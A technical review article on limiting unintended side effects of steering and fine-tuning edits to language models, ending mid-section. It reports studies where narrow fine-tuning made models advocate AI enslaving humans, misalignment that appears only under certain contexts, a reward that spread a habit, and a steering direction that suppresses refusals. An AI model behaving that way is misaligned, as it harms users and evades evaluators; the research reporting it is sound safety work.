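# Techniques for containing spillover in trait and value edits to language models

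## What spillover is and how containment is measured

Large language models have fairly stable dispositions, such as how flattering, cautious, playful or honest they are. A trait edit is a deliberate change to such a disposition, made by training the model further or by altering its internal computation while it runs. Most trait edits also cause unintended changes, called spillover. A technique contains an edit to the extent that it removes spillover while keeping the intended change.

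OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents in unusual detail why ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins. One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, "Nerdy", used a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) telling the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI also trained for this style with reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problems without those words.

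The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as everywhere else. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but over the course of training, mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without that prompt. According to OpenAI, the reward made the habit common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs became examples in later training, and the model then grew more likely to mention creatures whatever the prompt. OpenAI describes no comparison run without the reward, so this explanation rests on the audit and the timing. GPT-5.5 is decent further evidence, because it never launched with the Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had.

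OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. The habit persisted in GPT-5.5 because its training had started before anyone found the cause. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to an instruction forbidding talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

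Retiring the Nerdy setting was a repair that removed the intended change along with the unintended one. A contained edit would have kept ChatGPT playful under that setting, without the creature references, and left it unchanged everywhere else. Spillover can run from one trait to another, as when training for playfulness also produced goblin references, and from one context to another, as when those references appeared without the Nerdy prompt. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) hypothesizes that a trained habit spreads to more contexts when the training prompt elicits a persona close to the model's default one.

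### How developers edit a trait

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, it keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta). Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the activation, *h*.

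Many traits correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in this space. To find the direction, researchers run the model on prompts that bring the trait out and on prompts that do not, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the averages:

*d* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without the trait)

The averaging cancels what is particular to each question but leaves everything the trait prompts have in common, including what is unrelated to the trait. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for four values from 1,255 questions about climate. They found a large component shared by all four directions, which they interpreted as a general push towards sounding opinionated. They subtract it using the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between the directions.

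Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model writes:

*h′* = *h* + *αd*

The multiplier *α* is the steering coefficient. A larger positive value strengthens the trait more, and a negative value weakens it. Steering doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so the developer can restore the original model by no longer adding the vector.

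Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples, adjusting the model's weights so that the example answers become more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of the weight matrices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds, so that *W′* = *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, a LoRA of rank 32 trains 262,144 numbers, or about 1.6% as many. Even with so few trained numbers, LoRA can change every layer, as full fine-tuning can, and *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) uses "full-model fine-tuning" to cover both methods.

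Weight editing skips most of the training. The developer selects particular matrices or neurons and computes a change to them directly, usually so that they produce a new output for certain inputs. As with fine-tuning, the change persists in every later conversation.

Steering and fine-tuning cause spillover in different ways. A steering vector captures anything else the trait prompts had in common, and it acts on every input unless somebody restricts it. In fine-tuning, many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well, and the examples don't show how the model should behave on other inputs.

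### The net steering effect

The target effect of an edit is how much it changes the intended trait, and spillover is every other change it causes. Measuring them requires some choices. The measure that Pan and colleagues propose is a convenient starting point because it puts both on one scale.

They steer a model towards one value at a time, say social justice, and generate an answer to each question with and without steering. A second language model, the judge, sees both answers in random order and picks the one that places more emphasis on a named value, or declares a tie, which counts as half. The target effect is the share of questions on which the steered answer wins on the intended value. Spillover is the same share for each of the other values, averaged. The net steering effect is the difference:

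net steering effect = target effect − average spillover

A win rate of 50% means no measured difference from the unsteered model. Suppose a developer steers towards social justice on 100 questions, and the steered answer wins 60 times on social justice, 45 times on accuracy, 58 times on technology and economics, and 62 times on duties to future generations. The target effect is 60%, and average spillover is (45 + 58 + 62) / 3 = 55%. The net steering effect is the difference, 5 points, so the edit has had little effect specific to social justice.

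The average doesn't show that the edit raised concern for future generations more often than it raised social justice, so anyone using the measure should also look at the separate rates.

A subtler problem is that the net steering effect rises when the model gives other values less weight. With directions corrected for overlap, Pan and colleagues steered a small Llama model towards social justice and got a target effect of 60.5%, spillover of 37.2% and a net effect of 23.2 points. More than half of that net effect, 12.8 points, comes from answers that gave the other three values less weight than the unsteered model did. Pan and colleagues regard spillover at or below 50% as ideal. Under the broader definition of spillover as any unintended change, a drop to 37% also counts. The drop may be harmless, since an answer of limited length that says more about justice has less room to discuss costs.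 But if the aim is to leave other values unchanged, the relevant measure is the distance from 50% in either direction.

A study that checks only four values, or a similar handful of traits, will miss most side effects. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three small open models along roughly 50 directions each and had a judge score the output on 67 behaviours, from concision to refusal, on a scale of 1 to 4. Steering one behaviour produced 22 to 33 statistically significant side effects on average. The median side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for a random direction of the same kind. The number of side effects varied a good deal by trait. In the smallest model, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

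### Why strength matters in every comparison

The same direction can score well or badly depending on how hard one pushes. Pan and colleagues varied the coefficient for plain, uncorrected steering on 20 questions and got the following:

| Steering coefficient | Target effect | Average spillover | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62.5% | 63.1% | −0.6 |
| 20 | 65.6% | 64.6% | +1.0 |
| 26 | 68.1% | 63.7% | +4.4 |
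| 35 | 71.9% | 64.8% | +7.1 |
| 45 | 74.4% | 62.7% | +11.7 |

The paper argues that extra strength amplifies the target effect and the leakage in proportion. Its table does not really show this, since the target effect climbs while spillover stays about the same. The paper also warns that with so few questions, a swing of 10 points between neighbouring settings is within the noise, so I would not conclude much from the slope. A safer conclusion is that subtracting spillover removes some of the variation caused by the choice of questions. The setting of 26 was also run on 200 questions, giving a target effect of 55.2% and spillover of 49.4%. Both rates differ by 13 or 14 points from the small sample, but the net effect hardly changed (5.9 points against 4.4).

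Strength matters even more when a technique is reported to reduce spillover, because any technique can do that by weakening the edit. Ong and colleagues found that scores change almost linearly with the edit's coefficient, within the range where the text stays readable. So an edit that moves its target by 1 point and another trait by 0.25 should, at half strength, move them by about 0.5 and 0.125. The spillover is halved, but containment is no better because the spillover is still a quarter of the intended change.

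Techniques can be compared fairly in two ways. One is to adjust each technique until all of them move the intended trait equally far, then compare the side effects. The other is to hold fixed either the amount of steering or the damage to the writing. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) fixes the amount, and looks for the steering operation with the least collateral change under a given steering budget. Pan and colleagues' results show the effect of accounting for damage to the writing. On 100 questions, corrected steering alone had a net effect of 12.9 points, and adding a plain instruction to emphasise the value raised it to 37.3. But median perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, rose from 2.48 to 2.79, a sign of less natural prose. When they halved the steering coefficient, perplexity returned to 2.49 and the combination scored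 27.7. That was still much better than steering alone, but about 10 points of the first gain had come with worse text.

### Emergent misalignment

The most studied spillover comes from fine-tuning. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole and no comment on it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also began to say that AIs should enslave humans, praise Nazi ideology and give dangerous advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. This broad harmful behaviour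 after training on narrowly bad data is called emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues found no such broad misalignment in models trained on secure code, in models trained to comply with harmful requests, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The content of the answers therefore cannot be the whole cause, and Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters. Other researchers point to a "toxic persona" already present in the model, which the training strengthens, or to properties of the training process itself. The cause remains unsettled. Making the edit smaller does not prevent the effect, since later work produced it with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank.

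Most studies reduce emergent misalignment to one rate, the share of bad answers to those eight questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested how much that leaves out. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and scored each result on eight separate behaviours, among them deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and discrimination, using 3,202 test items. They dropped items from the training domain, trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and measured every change against the model before fine-tuning:

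shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The division expresses the change as a share of how much worse the rate could get. A rise from 50% to 60% gives a shift of 0.2, and so does a rise from 0% to 20%.

The single rate correlated with the overall size of the damage (rank correlation 0.84) but was poor at showing which behaviours were damaged. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code scored 0.00 on the standard questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18, and fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset scored 0.00 but shifted deception by 0.31. The deception figures need care, because the models were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of cases before fine-tuning, and the formula magnifies changes when little room for change remains.

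A loss of competence can look like a change of character. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift in the study, 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, so some of its bad answers may come from lost competence. At the other end, Qwen3.8-27B barely shifted (0.001), which could mean it is robust. Domingues and colleagues suggest instead that the training may have been weakened because, in 48 of the model's 64 layers, LoRA did not change the part that moves information between tokens. If so, this is another weak edit that looks well contained.

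Even harmless fine-tuning can lead a judge to mark some responses as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on scatological answers, and the judge marked 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent responses as misaligned. A rate of 6% after some other edit means little without that baseline. A rate of zero can also mislead, because misalignment may appear only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful data that looked aligned on the standard questions but became misaligned when a system prompt about coding resembled their training context.

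### Language models as judges

Nearly all the numbers above depend on a language model to judge the answers. People could do this, but the volume is large, and Pan and colleagues alone used about 350,000 votes. In the usual procedure for measuring emergent misalignment, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Researchers discard incoherent answers and count an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30.

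Gupta and colleagues re-scored one fixed set of answers under different judges and slightly different rules, such as whether a score exactly on the threshold counts, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also object that many judge prompts contain leading phrases, such as a worry that the answer might be harmful, which could bias the verdict. The threshold also affects the size of measured improvements. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a further round of training lowered misalignment by 1.6 percentage points with the threshold at 20 and by 6.7 points with it at 40, from the same scores. The direction was stable, since at least 96% of runs improved at every threshold.

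Judging which of two answers leans more towards a value is even harder. Pan and colleagues compared their judge with a second one from another company and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.51, and the annotators' agreement with each other was about 0.41, after excluding one whose labels matched nobody else's. The low agreement therefore seems to come partly from the task itself and partly from the wording of the question. When they gave the judge the same 50 comparisons in three phrasings, it preferred one of the two methods 20, 24 and 33 times.

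Judges agree much more closely on averages. Over hundreds of comparisons, the two judges put the best method's net effect at 15.3 and 15.4 points. Judges also agree more when the question is concrete. Ong and colleagues asked for a score on one named behaviour at a time, and a second judge's ranking of the outputs had a correlation of 0.93 with the first's. Agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share, and human checks are still limited. Domingues and colleagues, for example, used a single annotator.

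A comparison of two containment methods is more reliable when one judge scores both on the same questions than when their rates come from different papers. A change of judge or threshold can easily produce a gap of three or four points between papers.

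## Removing other traits from a steering vector

The least compute-intensive way to contain a steering edit is to remove other traits from the vector before using it. A developer who wants a more outgoing model, but not a more agreeable one, can extract a direction for each trait and subtract from the first the part it shares with the second. The subtraction takes a few lines of linear algebra, needs no training and adds almost no computation when the model runs. Results vary widely. Pan and colleagues more than doubled their net steering effect this way, but in a study of personality traits the subtraction removed much of the steering effect.

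### Subtracting the overlap

If *d*₁ is the unit vector for the target trait and *d*₂ is the unit vector for a trait that should not change, their inner product, *d*₁ · *d*₂, is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If it is 0.7, adding *d*₁ to an activation moves it by 1 along *d*₁ and by 0.7 along *d*₂.

Projection subtracts from *d*₁ its component along *d*₂:

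*r* = *d*₁ − (*d*₁ · *d*₂)*d*₂ = *d*₁ − 0.7*d*₂

The inner product of *r* with *d*₂ is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, so no multiple of *r* moves the activation along the protected direction. But *r* has length √0.51, or about 0.71, and its inner product with *d*₁ is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. At the same steering coefficient, *r* therefore moves the activation only about half as far along the target direction as *d*₁ does.

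Dividing *r* by 0.51 restores the full movement. The result is 1.96*d*₁ − 1.37*d*₂, which moves the activation by 1 along the target and by 0 along the protected direction. Its length is 0.71 / 0.51 = 1.4, so the developer now disturbs the activation 40% more than before, and larger disturbances tend to damage the writing. The price rises steeply with the overlap:

| Cosine between the two directions | Target movement left after projection | Length of the vector once restored |
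|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.29 |

Containing spillover requires subtracting only the part of the other trait's vector that it shares with the target vector, because subtracting the whole vector edits both traits. In the example above, *d*₁ − *d*₂ moves the activation by 0.3 along the target and by −0.3 along the other trait. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, subtracted a whole "compassionate" vector from an "outgoing" one. The steered model stayed highly extraverted and became less agreeable, a result they describe as trait isolation.

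If the directions for several protected traits overlap, subtracting the second trait's component from the steering vector can bring back some of the first. The usual remedy is to replace the protected directions with perpendicular ones that span the same space, then subtract the component along each.

### The inverse-Gram correction

Pan and colleagues correct for all the directions in one step. Steering with *K* directions adds *α*₁*d*₁ + … + *α*ₖ*d*ₖ to the activation. The movement this causes along each direction is *Gα*, where *G* is the Gram matrix of the directions and *α* is the list of coefficients. Let *w* be the list of movements the developer wants. Plain steering uses *w* as the coefficients, so the movement is *Gw*, which mixes the traits. The correction uses *α* = *G*⁻¹*w*, so the movement is *GG*⁻¹*w* = *w*.

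In the two-trait example, *G* has ones on the diagonal and 0.7 elsewhere, and its inverse has 1.96 on the diagonal and −1.37 elsewhere. Requesting a movement of 1 along the first trait and 0 along the second gives the coefficients 1.96 and −1.37, the same as projection followed by rescaling.

With a single target trait, the projected and corrected vectors can differ only in length, however many traits are protected. If no direction is a combination of the others, only one line in the space of the *K* directions is perpendicular to all the protected ones, and both vectors lie on it. The correction has an advantage over projection only when a developer wants to move several traits at once, each by a chosen amount.

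The corrected vector is also the shortest one that produces the requested movements, because any other vector that produces them has an added component perpendicular to all *K* directions. Pan and colleagues reach the same formula from an objective that rewards emphasis on the requested values and penalises the size of the disturbance. The objective also includes how much each direction changes the emphasis a judge finds in the finished text, but they left this measure out because their estimates were around 0.01, with a spread across questions about 12 times the average. The resulting formula ensures that the edit does not move the activation along the protected directions at the steered layer, but it does not guarantee that emphasis on the protected values stays the same in the text.

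### How extraction creates the overlap

The overlap between two trait directions depends heavily on how researchers extract them. Pan and colleagues extracted directions for the same four climate values in four ways and compared the condition numbers of the resulting Gram matrices. The condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, is 1 for perpendicular directions and grows as the directions become redundant.

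Their "contrast" directions compare a persona prompt, such as an environmental justice advocate, with a neutral prompt, and average the difference over all the questions. On Llama-3.2-3B, the cosines between these directions range from 0.54 to 0.87 and the condition number is 24.4. Every persona turns a neutral assistant into an advocate for something, so that change appears in all four directions. The condition number falls to 14.2 with a single pair of prompts instead of an average, and to 7.8 with principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which the differences vary most and in doing so removes some of the shared change.

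The fourth method trains a classifier to recognise questions that involve a given value, and uses the classifier's weights as the direction. Neither group of questions contains text that argues for a value, so training favours only the features that tell the groups apart. The resulting directions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most about 0.2 and a condition number of 1.9, but they have almost nothing in common with the contrast directions for the same values. Recognising that a question concerns justice is a different task from writing an answer that stresses it. Pan and colleagues regard the classifier directions as having almost no effect on behaviour. Their results on an 8B model support this, with a net steering effect of 0.1 points, but on the 3B model these directions scored 5.8 points, level with uncorrected contrast directions.

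The baseline also matters. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) extracted directions for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) by subtracting the average activation on low-trait text from the average on high-trait text. Both kinds of text express a personality, so the subtraction should largely cancel whatever is common to expressing any personality. That may be why most of their cosines are smaller than those in the climate study, between −0.55 and 0.68, though the models and traits also differ.

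Overlapping directions do not always produce overlapping behaviour. When Pan and colleagues used the same personas as ordinary prompts on 20 questions, each persona raised its own value by an average of 2.2 points on a ten-point scale and lowered the others by 0.3. This is an early sign that cosine similarity between directions predicts side effects poorly.

### Results on four climate values

The main experiment steered Llama-3.2-3B towards each of the four values in turn (accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations) on 200 questions.

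| Directions | Correction | Target effect | Average spillover | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast (average) | none | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Contrast (average) | inverse Gram | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |
| Principal component | none | 53.3% | 49.6% | 3.7 |
| Principal component | inverse Gram | 57.5% | 49.5% | 7.8 |
| Single prompt pair | none | 52.1% | 48.2% | 3.2 |
| Single prompt pair | inverse Gram | 53.4% | 46.9% | 6.4 |

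The main improvement, from 5.9 to 14.0 points, is statistically significant (p < 0.001). But about four fifths of it comes from spillover falling from 49.4%, which was already almost neutral, to 42.9%. That is worse for a developer who wants the other values left alone. The corrected principal-component directions have a smaller net effect but look better contained, since their target effect rose by 4.2 points and spillover stayed at 49.5%.

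Human annotators also favoured the correction, but in their labels it strengthened the target effect and barely changed spillover. In a sample of 240 comparisons, they picked the steered answer as stressing the intended value more 33% of the time with the correction and 15% without it. For the other values, the rates were 14% and 12%.

Steering strength may explain part of the result. For this model's Gram matrix, the corrected vectors are 1.3 to 2.2 times as long as the uncorrected ones at the same coefficient. Pan and colleagues describe the correction as only a change of coefficients, and median perplexity rose from 2.36 to 2.55, which would fit stronger steering, though judged fluency did not change. If they did not shorten the corrected vectors, the fair comparison is with uncorrected steering at a higher coefficient. Their test of different strengths on 20 questions allows a rough version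 of this comparison. Corrected steering at a coefficient of 26 scored 10.4, and uncorrected steering at 45, which gives a vector of similar length, scored 11.7. One step down, corrected steering at 20 scored 13.3 and uncorrected steering at 35 scored 7.1. These samples are too small to settle the matter, but a comparison at equal length on all 200 questions could.

The correction did not work for every value. With contrast directions, it gave net effects of 23.2 points for social justice, 16.3 for accuracy and 13.4 for technology and economics, but only 2.7 for duties to future generations. The steered answer won on that last value just 48.8% of the time, so the steering did not strengthen it. Measured by individual judge votes, the net effect for this value was 5.8 before the correction and 4.6 after it. On Qwen2.5-7B, the net effect for the same value fell from −7.9 to −11.2. Corrected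 principal-component directions failed on social justice instead (−5.4).

Pan and colleagues conclude that a direction sometimes contains too little of the value it is named after, and that no correction can add what is missing. This problem can't be predicted from the Gram matrix. Projecting out the other three values leaves social justice and duties to future generations with nearly the same share of their movement along their own directions (0.21 and 0.22), yet social justice had the best result and duties to future generations had the worst.

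Gains on other models were smaller. For Llama-3.1-8B, the main text reports improvements of 2.4 to 4.4 points on 100 questions, while a fuller appendix table gives 0.4 to 2.8 points. Both ranges are close to the noise. On Qwen2.5-7B, the contrast directions improved from 2.5 to 7.2 points, but spillover stayed at about 57%, and all the improvement came from the target effect.

The correction helped more in a test on medical ethics, where the result rose from 2.5 to 14.2 points even though the values overlapped much less (a condition number of 5.3). Most of that gain came from one value, reliance on evidence, which rose from −2.7 to 32.6, while duties of care fell from 10.3 to 5.7. Splitting the climate values into 8, 10 or 12 raised the condition number to as much as 330, and the correction added 10 to 12.5 points. So more overlap does not reliably lead to a larger gain.

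Plain prompting did about as well as any of these methods. Asking the model to "please emphasize" the value scored 16.9 points on the same 200 questions, against 14.0 for corrected steering, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.23). The prompt's wording matters a great deal. On a subset of 50 questions, corrected steering scored 15.3 points, while three prompt phrasings scored 12.6, 21.5 and 29.2. The best phrasing assigned the model a persona. Steering has the advantage of a numerical setting for each value, which is hard to express in a sentence, and the two methods combine well.

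### When removing the overlap weakens the trait

Bhandari and colleagues tried strict orthogonality, making all five personality directions perpendicular to each other. This removed the dependencies between traits but caused a "substantial drop in steering efficacy", for which they give no figures. They instead removed overlap only between pairs of traits with a cosine above 0.5. In their table of cosines, only extraversion and openness (0.68) qualify, along with agreeableness and neuroticism (−0.55) if the threshold applies to absolute values.

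With this compromise, Llama-3-8B's trait scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, averaged 2.64 points higher when it was steered up than when it was steered down. Bhandari and colleagues scored each steered model only on the trait they were steering, so the remaining spillover is unknown.

The size of the overlap does not explain why strict removal failed here but helped in the climate study, since on geometry alone the personality traits would lose less. Based on the published cosines, projecting each personality trait off the other four would keep between 0.43 and 0.70 of its movement along its own direction, compared with 0.21 to 0.60 for the climate values.

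A better explanation is what the directions share. The climate directions share a general push towards sounding opinionated, which no developer needs in order to emphasise accuracy. The personality directions probably share part of the traits themselves. Extraverted and open answers both sound enthusiastic and eager for new experiences, so subtracting one trait from the other removes some of the behaviour the judge scores. Bhandari and colleagues similarly argue that some traits depend on shared structure the model needs for coherent text, and that removing it pushes the activation away from the range in which the model normally works.

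Each added protected trait also shrinks the space in which the target direction can vary. In four of their models, three principal components account for 93% to 96% of the variation among the five trait directions, and their method projects every direction onto a small shared subspace before steering. If that subspace has three dimensions, the directions for the four other traits will normally span it, so projecting out all four leaves nothing of the target direction.

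The two studies also measured success differently. Bhandari and colleagues measured the strength of the trait, so they would have counted a weaker but more specific cleaned vector as a failure. Pan and colleagues looked mainly at specificity, and their correction raised the target effect by only 1.6 points, though it may also have steered the model more strongly. The results are therefore closer than they first appear.

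Removal can also backfire when the developer wants two strongly overlapping traits to move together. When Pan and colleagues requested accuracy together with technology and economics (cosine 0.62), corrected steering scored 5.5 points and uncorrected steering scored −0.5. For social justice together with duties to future generations (cosine 0.87), uncorrected steering scored 15.5 and corrected steering 3.5. The correction needs large coefficients of opposite sign to control two nearly parallel directions separately, which is unnecessary when the request is for both. In their data, uncorrected steering becomes the better method somewhere between cosines of 0.62 and 0.76.

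They propose a softer version, (*G* + *βI*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix and *β* is a small positive number. With *β* = 0.1, steering toward social justice alone takes coefficients a little over half as large as with *G*⁻¹. Social justice moves by 0.72 of the requested amount, and 0.17 spills over to duties to future generations. They calculated these figures from the Gram matrix and have not tested the softer version on generated text.

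Removing other traits completely from a steering vector is most promising when there are only a few traits to protect, their cosine similarities with the vector are moderate, and the part they share with it has little to do with the target trait. If the shared part belongs to the target trait, removing only some of it is safer.

### Training each vector around the earlier ones

Projection and the inverse-Gram correction assume that directions stay valid while other steering is active, which Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) dispute in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*. If a developer steers extraversion at one layer and agreeableness at a later one, the extraversion vector changes every activation that reaches the later layer. The agreeableness vector was computed from activations without that change, so it may no longer point the right way.

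Their method, sequential adaptive steering, builds the vectors in order:

1. Train a classifier to separate high-trait from low-trait text using the activations at one layer. Its weights become the first steering vector.
2. Run the training text for the second trait through the model, both unsteered and with the first vector added at randomly chosen strengths.
3. Train the second classifier on the mixture, and use its weights as the second vector.
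4. Continue with the remaining traits, with all the earlier vectors active at random strengths.

Because the first vector is applied at random strengths, how far it moves an activation is unrelated to whether the text is high or low in the second trait. A classifier that relied on that movement would make mistakes, so training pushes its weights towards ignoring it. The new vector ends up roughly perpendicular to the earlier shifts. Unlike the inverse-Gram correction, this procedure gives no exact guarantee, and the result can depend on the order in which the traits are handled.

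Hoppe and colleagues tested the method mainly on Llama-3-8B, aiming for high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism, with the other two Big Five traits unchanged. The steered model came close to this profile, whereas the traits of a model fine-tuned for the profile barely changed. Independently trained vectors made the output incoherent before the traits had shifted much. Across steering strengths, the sequential vectors reached higher trait scores than the independent ones at any given perplexity.

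The method clearly helps to combine several vectors, but the evidence that it contains spillover is weaker. Hoppe and colleagues tested side effects only within the Big Five. The model's answers were at most 20 tokens long, a GPT-4 judge scored them, and the range of steering strengths the researchers accepted allowed perplexity to rise by up to 50%.

Classifier weights steered well in this study but poorly in the climate one, probably because the training data differed. Hoppe and colleagues trained their classifiers on text that displayed a trait, while Pan and colleagues trained theirs on questions about a topic.

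### Removing a single word

Sometimes the unwanted part of a steering vector is a component that makes a particular word more likely. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) extracted a vector for explaining things by analogy, by comparing prompts that asked for an analogy with prompts that asked for a literal explanation. At coefficients above 2, the steered models' output collapsed. Xu traced this to the word "Imagine", which opens many analogies. The direction that raises the probability of that token made up about 10% of the vector's length, and at high strength it overwhelmed everything else.

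Xu projected out that one direction, which shortened the vector by only 1% to 5%. The change is small because the squared lengths of perpendicular components add, so a component a tenth as long as the vector accounts for only a hundredth of its squared length. The cleaned vector raised the combined score for analogy quality, fluency and instruction-following from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5 on Google's Gemma-2-9B. A random vector of the same length left the score unchanged.

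Projecting a word out of a steering vector has a narrow benefit. At moderate coefficients, the original and cleaned vectors performed about equally well, and the Gemma models still deteriorated at coefficients of 1.5 or more with the cleaned vector. The method fixes one identifiable fault, and somebody has to notice that fault first, which is easy when the model repeats a word and harder when it becomes slightly more evasive.

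### Many vectors steer alike

A developer can remove other traits from a steering vector and keep the target effect only if that effect does not depend on the vector's exact direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that the exact direction is not needed. When the steering strength *α* is small, adding the vector *v* changes the model's output scores by approximately *αJv*, where *J* is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the scores respond to small changes in the activation. If *J* maps some vector *v*₀ to zero, adding any multiple of *v*₀ to *v* leaves this change the same. A developer therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone which of these vectors is the "real" trait direction.

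Tests of the idea covered five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed trait scores by an average of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. Two extraction methods, the difference of averages and principal component analysis, gave different vectors for the same trait, with cosines between them ranging from −0.54 to 0.32 across traits. Yet the trait scores they produced differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

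Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Two vectors that point in nearly opposite directions and produce similar scores may both have had little effect on the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath inferred the size of the space that *J* maps to zero from how few directions the activations vary along, but the model's output could still respond to a direction along which its activations rarely vary. On prompts like those used for extraction, adding a perpendicular vector changed truthfulness and agreeableness scores by about 0.7 standard deviations, which is not small.

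Their comparison of raw output scores matters most for containment. They added a vector perpendicular to the steering vector and equal to it in length, then measured how far the next-token scores moved. The shift was 54% to 105% as large as the shift from steering itself. So vectors that score alike on the chosen trait can still change the rest of the output in different ways.

This lets a developer choose the vector with the fewest side effects among those with a similar target effect. The inverse-Gram correction bases that choice on a short list of protected directions and the vector's length, and does not account for how the rest of the network responds.

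## Predicting what later layers do with a steering vector

Cleaning a steering vector controls the activation only at the layer where the developer adds it. Every later layer takes the changed activation as input, so what it adds to the residual stream also changes. Before the model outputs the next token, these changes can shift a trait that the cleaned vector did not affect at the steered layer.

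### Why a perpendicular vector can still move a protected trait

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives that when a developer adds *αv* at one layer, the final activation contains *αv* plus the altered output of every later layer. For a small push, the shift at a later layer is roughly *αJv*, where *J* is now the Jacobian between the two layers. If the model later detects the protected trait by taking the inner product of the activation with a vector *r*, steering changes the result by roughly *α* *r* · (*Jv*). Projection sets a different inner product to zero, the one between *v* and the protected direction at the steered layer.

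Suppose activations have only two coordinates, the first for the target trait and the second for the protected one, and the later layers add 0.4 times the first to the second. The vector (1, 0) is perpendicular to the protected direction (0, 1), but the later layers turn it into (1, 0.4), which shifts the protected trait by 0.4.

The effect of steering can change a lot in later layers. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), steering rotated the activation at the last token by about 12° at the steered layer and by more than 40° at the final layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that the shift was almost uniform one layer after steering, with cosines of at least 0.8, and then gradually became less aligned, though the cosines stayed above 0.3.

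In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that steering along a "compliant persona" direction sharply reduced refusals through its effect on later layers, even though the direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosines of −0.18 and −0.28 in two models). Many of the steered answers were incoherent, however. Ong and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim in which steering vectors still interfered with each other's effects on behaviour after being made perpendicular.

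### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues measured these effects in generated text, in the study of 67 behaviours described earlier. For each behaviour, they extracted a direction from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They steered only with directions that reliably changed the behaviour they were extracted for, which left 52 in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

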